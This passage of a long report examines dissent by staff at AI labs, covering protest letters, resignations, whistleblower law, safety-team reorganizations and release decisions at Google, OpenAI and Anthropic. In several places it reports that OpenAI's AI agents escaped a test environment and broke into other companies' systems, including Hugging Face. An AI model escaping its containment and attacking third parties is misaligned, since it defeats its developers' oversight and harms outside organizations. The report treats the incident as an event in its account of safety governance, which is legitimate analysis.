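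The employees who signed the letter against Project Maven were only about 5 percent of Google's workforce, and a dozen resignations could not have halted a project at a company that size. Google conceded partly because the contract was small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though it might have led to far larger ones. Google was also competing hard for AI researchers who could easily work elsewhere. Maven continued with other contractors.

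In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, and the executives who announced the change cited global competition for leadership in AI. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on April 27 that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a new protest letter. The protest failed; within about a week, according to Fortune (2026), Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, turned to a union vote.

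By then, a company had much more to lose by refusing. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. The 2026 protest also had far fewer signatures than the 2018 one, even though the company had grown a great deal.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

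OpenAI could not have replaced over 700 specialists in a week, or probably in a year, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to resign easy to believe. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

It is unclear how much safety concerns influenced the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. But the board's job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and it had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. It could not enforce its decision once the staff refused to work under it. Employees can use this kind of leverage for whatever most of them want, so a board that slows a company down for good reasons could face the same revolt.

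### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues had left in a smaller group about three years earlier because they disagreed with the company's direction, including its approach to safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI continued without them, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 was competing closely with Anthropic.

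*Racing to the Precipice* presents a model in which adding a competitor usually makes every team less careful. Anthropic's founders hoped instead that a careful competitor would push the others to improve. Whichever is true, they were no longer at OpenAI in November 2023, when its board reportedly asked Amodei to replace Altman and he declined.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

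The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the first day's total, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put it at 1,324 by August 2. As Mowshowitz relates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

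| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is the least reliable because some signatories work outside its AI lab. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The senior signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

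Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The protest was unusual because some of the signatories ran the companies. The signatories did not object to a particular launch or training run, and none threatened to stop work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the statement did not call on any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

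The mild wording attracted signatures. Mowshowitz thought it said about as much as it could without losing important signatories, since people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called it "softpedaling." He argued that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed as sharply about whether it would collapse.

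A company also gives up little by endorsing a request directed at someone else. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cites New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

The statement was still useful to people with doubts. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. An engineer who had assumed that nobody else was worried could now see more than a thousand signatures, and knowing that others are worried makes joint action easier. But *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, includes 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134. Some of these signers may have wanted privacy, but nearly a quarter is a lot for a statement that the chief executive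 of the largest group had signed.

### What followed the statement

Calls to slow down became more specific in September. New York State Assembly (2026) carries a letter dated September 4 from the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing themselves. Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend.)

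On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the July statement and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
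- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Amodei's proposals the same day. Amodei later suggested five elements for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

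The July statement may have made this more likely, and Amodei borrowed its name for his goal. But he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to advance much faster that summer, and he feared that more capable agents could cause a catastrophe if they behaved as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face. He had also signed the statement himself, so it is weak evidence that employees persuaded a reluctant decision-maker.

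The request was addressed to the US government, which disagreed with the labs on the main point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause because China would not. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation a few days later, though he then said he would form an AI task force.

### Coxon's resignation

On the day Bessent spoke, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed the July statement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports his charge that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff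 understood the risks but were trying to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon had almost none of the usual leverage, because he had worked at Anthropic for four months and the company could carry on without him. Axios' *Scoop* reports that his post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he was leaving the industry, so he took no knowledge to a rival.

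Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him while remaining at the company. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

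Their support made the resignation more effective. Coxon could speak without worrying about his job, but he had been at the company for only four months, so a reader could suspect that he had misunderstood it. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, was unlikely to have misunderstood it and could confirm what Coxon said from inside.

Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, but the resignation is not among the essay's stated reasons, and he had already signed the July statement. Nolan links the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to employees' concerns, but the companies were also investigating what their models had done, which is enough to explain a pause. Coxon clearly reached the public, but there is no comparable evidence that he changed a decision at Anthropic.

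### A pledge to stop together

Someone who stops work alone bears the full burden and barely slows the race. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge to address this. Signers would stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed.

Employees would first say in a survey whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. A website would then show the number of signatures at each lab without naming the labs. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The inspiration was synthetic biologists' agreement to stop working toward "mirror life," organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

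The pledge depends on support at the least willing lab. The proposal names seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would is about 8 percent (0.7⁷). With only three labs, it would be 34 percent, but the others could catch up during the stoppage. One commenter estimated that the labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need them to take part.

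The personal risks are also much higher than for signing a statement. People could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify that a signatory works at a lab. Its author could not lead the project and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to take it up.

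A walkout may also become less effective over time. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Labs still need people to decide what to try and to judge the results, but if AI systems can keep much of the work going, a stoppage will disrupt a lab less and the staff will have less bargaining power. In reply to the commenter, the proposal's author agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major impact.

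### The antitrust suit

Coordination between companies carries a legal risk. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed on September 12 to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

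The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down for safety, but not to one company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption. Yet in their complaint they trace the alleged coordination to the July statement, in which employees asked the government to act. Filing a suit does not show that anyone broke the law, and leaders who praise each other's proposals in public have not necessarily agreed to anything.

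A lab that slows down alone may fall behind, but its lawyers now have a reason to advise against joint commitments, since labs that slow down together may have to defend themselves in court. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

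It's less clear how antitrust law would treat a pledge among employees. American law protects much joint action by workers over pay and conditions, but that protection might not extend to a walkout across competing companies intended to slow down their products.

### Staying or leaving

People who have the same fears about AI disagree about whether to work at a frontier lab. Amodei gives the fullest case for staying. He argues that refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He also argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top."

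He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. On this view, cautious people who leave give up influence over both their own lab and its rivals. Another reason to stay at the frontier, according to Pachocki, is that researchers may need more powerful AI to make later systems safe.

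According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon considered the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure the labs are under, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. If people at every lab reason this way, nobody stops. Coxon urged researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. The pledge proposal adds that if the people who understand AI best keep building it, the public may conclude that the risks are small.

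Mowshowitz also doubts the race to the top. He argues that a lab that tries to be first encourages others to hurry, and that it could set the same good example from second place. Hirschman noticed a similar trap among officials who stayed in government during the Vietnam War. The worse the policy became, the more important it seemed to keep a moderate voice inside, and that reasoning can justify staying forever.

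Some of this disagreement is about checkable facts. Amodei's account of recruits is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Better evidence would be OpenAI and Google giving outside evaluators employee-like access after Anthropic did, with records from the time showing that they were responding to Anthropic and not to a new law or the Hugging Face incident.

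How the labs act under pressure matters even more. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what racing would lead it to do later. His account supports staying for now, though four months is a short time to judge from. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. The most useful evidence would be cases in which insiders asked for a delay while a rival was close, whether or not the company agreed.

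Whether someone should stay also depends on what they do at the lab. Coxon helped make models more capable. If Anthropic could easily replace him, his leaving barely slowed the company but did little harm to the safety effort, and he gained the freedom to speak. If not, his leaving slowed the work he was worried about. Hubinger's departure would take an experienced critic away from the safety work, and his replacement might be less willing to say in public that the company has no plan. Hubinger therefore has a much stronger case for staying than Coxon did, provided that managers act on what he tells them.

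## What happens to dissenters and whether their gains last

People who stay and keep objecting can lose their influence without losing their jobs. Organizations have several ways to sideline them, and gains they have already won can disappear afterward.

### Ways of sidelining a dissenter

J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his influence through an inquiry into his character. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission, by then led by Lewis Strauss, drew up charges. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends before and during the war and a false story he had told security officers in 1943, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

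Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes part of the cross-examination at Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing. He maintained that his committee had not permanently opposed the hydrogen bomb. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, then read him the words he had signed in 1949, that "a super bomb should never be produced." Oppenheimer also testified that he had not known Glenn Seaborg's views before the committee met. Robb produced a letter Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer two weeks before the meeting, and Oppenheimer conceded that his testimony was untrue.

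These exchanges damaged Oppenheimer's credibility but had no bearing on whether his military advice was sound. The hearing board found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld the result 4 to 1, citing his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb. The charges had some basis, since he had lied to security officers. But Strauss had been his leading opponent on the bomb, and the FBI was passing Strauss reports of Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers. In 2022 the Energy Department voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

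Decision-makers can also leave the critics in place and start a competing unit. By 1951 Edward Teller thought that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, and he campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed the idea, but Teller won over the Air Force, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its first two test devices failed, and Los Alamos built the first hydrogen bomb without it. Still, Livermore gave supporters of new weapons a permanent laboratory that did not need the sceptics' approval. They also argued that competition would produce better designs, so they may not have intended to bypass the sceptics.

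In January 1973 Richard Nixon moved to eliminate a whole channel for dissent. He announced that he would abolish the President's Science Advisory Committee and the White House science office, and he gave the science adviser's duties to the head of the National Science Foundation. The official reason was to reduce the White House staff, and he did abolish other offices in the same reorganization. But committee members had also angered him by opposing his missile defense plans and the supersonic transport, and both reasons probably contributed.

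Paul Moore's job as head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS was to challenge its chief executive, James Crosby. Moore warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. Crosby dismissed him in late 2004 and replaced him with a sales manager who, according to Moore, had no experience of managing risk. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, settled it and agreed to keep quiet. He spoke out in 2009, after the government had rescued the bank, and Crosby resigned from a senior post at the financial regulator.

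Crosby denied dismissing Moore for his warnings, and the accounting firm KPMG, which the bank hired to investigate, sided with the bank. Moore's warnings only partly matched the bank's failure. He had mainly criticized retail sales, but a parliamentary inquiry later found that the largest losses came from corporate lending.

George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against escalating the Vietnam War from 1964 until he left in 1966, while keeping his post and his access. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, described in *The Atlantic* in 1968 how the administration made Ball its in-house devil's advocate, which he called the domestication of dissenters. Officials regularly invited Ball to speak, so he could feel he had done his duty and they could feel they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued.

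Thomson's account may overstate how cynical the process was. President Johnson read Ball's memos and argued with him about them, and Ball later wrote that Johnson used the "devil's advocate" label to hide a real disagreement from the press. Either way, regular invitations to object are weak evidence of influence. If the tester in the insulin pump case gets ten minutes at every launch meeting but no launch plan ever changes, the meetings may mostly reassure everyone else.

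### How common retaliation is

Estimates of how often dissenters suffer retaliation vary widely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. In a 2010 government survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the retaliation rate among American workers who had reported misconduct was 44 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2020.

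The studies measured different things. Dyck and his colleagues looked only at frauds serious enough to become public, where companies had the most to hide. The surveys depend on what people perceive. Such a large rise in three years may also be partly due to changes in how the survey was run. None of these figures is a good estimate of the risk for an engineer who emails a manager about a test result.

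In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and concluded that a whistleblower's situation, such as how much support they had, might predict retaliation better than their personal characteristics. If so, a supportive manager may protect dissenters more than a more tactful messenger would. They also found that the factors they studied were better at predicting whether people intended to report wrongdoing than whether they actually did. A lab may therefore learn little about what its staff will do by asking whether they would speak up.

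### Safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly since 2024. The teams had different purposes, and their leaders did not all leave in protest:

| Team | Purpose | What happened | Company's explanation | Its leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | Its work would continue across the research teams | Jan Leike and co-leader Ilya Sutskever resigned first |
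| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and society were ready for AI that matches people at most work | Ended in October 2024 | It supported its leader's wish to do independent policy research | Miles Brundage resigned, wanting more freedom to publish |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI development true to OpenAI's founding mission | Disbanded in February 2026 | The team's work was ending | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist," then left by August |
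| Safety systems | Aligning models and testing for dangerous abilities | Merged into research in July 2026 | Safety staff would influence decisions earlier | Johannes Heidecke left |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Reportedly split up in July 2026 | OpenAI denied disbanding it | Dylan Scandinaro moved to a narrower role |

Leike's departure is the clearest protest. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the company's supply. Achiam, by contrast, gave a routine explanation. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he said the seven-person team's research was "wrapping up."

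There is a reasonable case for some of these changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. A separate safety team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and hard to change. But critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay a product. Its safety reviewers may also report to the same executive as the people improving the models.

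The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about wording. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that these accounts describe much the same arrangement. It also gives the best argument for the change, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

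In August, after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. The new structure therefore did not prevent all caution. But OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision, so the slowdown does not show whether safety staff could have forced it over their bosses' objections.

Resignations may affect whether dissenters' gains last more than the organization chart does. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). A new leader can run a team with the same name and budget but may not know which risks their predecessor had argued about or which executives had promised to address them.

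### Firings that are hard to judge

Several AI researchers and executives have lost their jobs soon after raising concerns. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and questioned its safeguards against child exploitation. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. In Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him shortly before he was to present safety concerns to its leadership. The timing is suspicious in both cases, but it does not by itself establish the motive.

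The firings of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026 left a fuller public record. All three worked on safety at OpenAI, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out their replies:

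- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside group that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the attack. He said the company told him only that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing company secrets.
- Wang said she was fired over access to an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work, she wrote, and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

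OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside group, but that it agreed with their safety recommendations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety group. These could suggest a leak, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

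The public evidence does not show which side is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff now have a reason to avoid outside safety groups, because they cannot easily tell which conversation led to Korbak losing his job. A clear written explanation would reduce that harm, at least among staff who believed it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law to protect frontier lab staff specifically. According to the text on FindLaw, it bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

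Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

Existing law protects a wider group in California, New York and the European Union when they make some other disclosures:

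| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
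| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Employers, authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

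Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Executives are suitable recipients for such a warning under SB 53, but the employees would also need reasonable cause to believe that an escaped model could do catastrophic damage. If they feared only $200 million in damage, that part of the law would not protect them.

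Dissenters would be in a stronger position if OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking the promise would be a violation that any employee could report.

The law also shifts the burden of proof in retaliation cases. An employee must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have fired the person anyway. At Thiokol, by contrast, the burden fell on the engineers, who had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update them monthly, and send the reports to directors each quarter, which would make it harder for a middle manager to bury one.

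### Gaps in the protection

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the California law. The law leaves unclear how many employees count as "covered," and it excludes contractors, whom labs often hire to look for dangerous behavior in models. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed contractors during drafting. State fines for retaliation are at most $10,000, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes, though an employee's own lawsuit could cost the company far more. If a report reveals a danger but no violation of the law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act.

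Going to an outside safety group is riskier still. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The law therefore probably did not protect Korbak, Balesni and Wang's contacts with METR or Redwood, though it might protect an earlier report of the same danger to a manager. Companies have good reasons to keep their secrets from private groups they have not approved, but those groups may understand a technical warning much better than a government office would.

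New York's law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 without the employee protections in its original version, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The omission matters less because the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and dangers to a single person.

The European Union covers more people and has stronger powers. Koivula and Koch write that workers can go to the public in certain situations, such as an urgent threat or a risk of retaliation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The fines are for breaches of the AI Act, not for retaliation. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act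 Whistleblower Tool* reports that the Commission promises feedback to people who use its anonymous reporting tool within three months, or six in exceptional cases, so an engineer who reports a week before a launch may not hear back until long after it.

No US federal law specifically protects AI staff who report dangers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many AI dangers are not illegal. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues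 thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

### The labs' own policies

Some labs have also promised to protect dissenters. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy describes how staff can report problems and prohibits retaliation, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised an anonymous process for reporting failures to follow it. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

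A policy does little to help dissenters if a separate contract penalizes them financially for speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Kokotajlo's refusal probably helped employees who left later, because it exposed a penalty that others might have accepted in private.

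### What makes a gain last

When a company can withdraw a promise on its own, the promise lasts only as long as its leaders still want it. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after seven years, and OpenAI's pledge of computing power did not save the Superalignment team. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its preparedness framework while slowing Astra under it. OpenAI had reason to update the framework, since much of it dated from 2023, but it can also change the threshold at which the framework requires it to stop.

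A gain is harder to undo when someone else must consent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a company will want to drop a safety rule. If it can do so alone, the rule has about a 33 percent chance of lasting five years (0.8⁵). If a legislature must also agree, and does so one time in five, the yearly risk falls to 4 percent and the rule has about an 82 percent chance of lasting five years (0.96⁵). This protection is weaker if the company can lobby the legislature successfully. New York's lawmakers cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect.

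SB 53 is stricter than a voluntary promise but looser than a fixed rule. A large developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it, but must publish the change and a justification. Ignoring the framework while it is in force breaks the law, which gives employees something specific to report if the framework is clearly worded.

The wording was already in dispute by February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company's framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models able to act on their own over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Without a good measure, the company is left to decide for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold.

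The history of the White House science office shows that a law can keep an advisory office open but can't make a president want its advice. Nixon could abolish the earlier advisory committee because it existed at the president's discretion. In 1976 Congress created a new science office by statute, and it has survived every president since. Yet its top post stood empty for nearly two years after Donald Trump took office in 2017.

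Treaties need the consent of other countries, so they take longer to win and are usually harder to abandon. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests lasted less than three years, whereas the 1963 treaty's ban on tests in the atmosphere has held between the countries that signed it that year. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who might have uncovered the secret Soviet weapons program.

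## Decisions to hold back or release AI models

A frontier lab's safety rules matter most in the weeks before a release, when its staff have test results and a launch date, and a rival usually has a similar model. The decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 are easier to judge when compared with three earlier ones, in which staff who had doubts mostly did not get their way.

### Google's chatbot

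Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use the program, which became known as LaMDA. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives had repeatedly turned them down, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it, and both researchers left that year to start a chatbot company.

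At that point, the people who wanted a release had to justify it. Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot that made things up could embarrass a company known for reliable search results. Safety reviewers were therefore only part of the reason for its caution.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By January, according to the *New York Times*, Google was planning to approve AI products faster and reconsidering how much risk it would accept. In March 2023, it opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public.

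The *Times* also reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the report. Google said these debates were why it had released Bard as a limited experiment. If so, the reviewers' dissent changed how Bard was released but did not stop the launch.

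Competition from ChatGPT best explains why Google changed its mind. The reviewers' objections to Bard were similar to the executives' own objections to LaMDA, but by 2023 waiting meant leaving the market to a rival.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

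OpenAI already had a written framework with risk thresholds, but a tight schedule can make a threshold easier to pass even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a dangerous behavior appears once in every 1,000 trials. A team with time for 3,000 trials has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With time for only 500 trials, the chance falls to about 39 percent, so the model is much more likely to pass.

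Competition probably explains the schedule, since the *Journal* reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference. These reports don't show that a safety tester formally asked for a delay and was refused. The staff's complaints became public two months after the launch.

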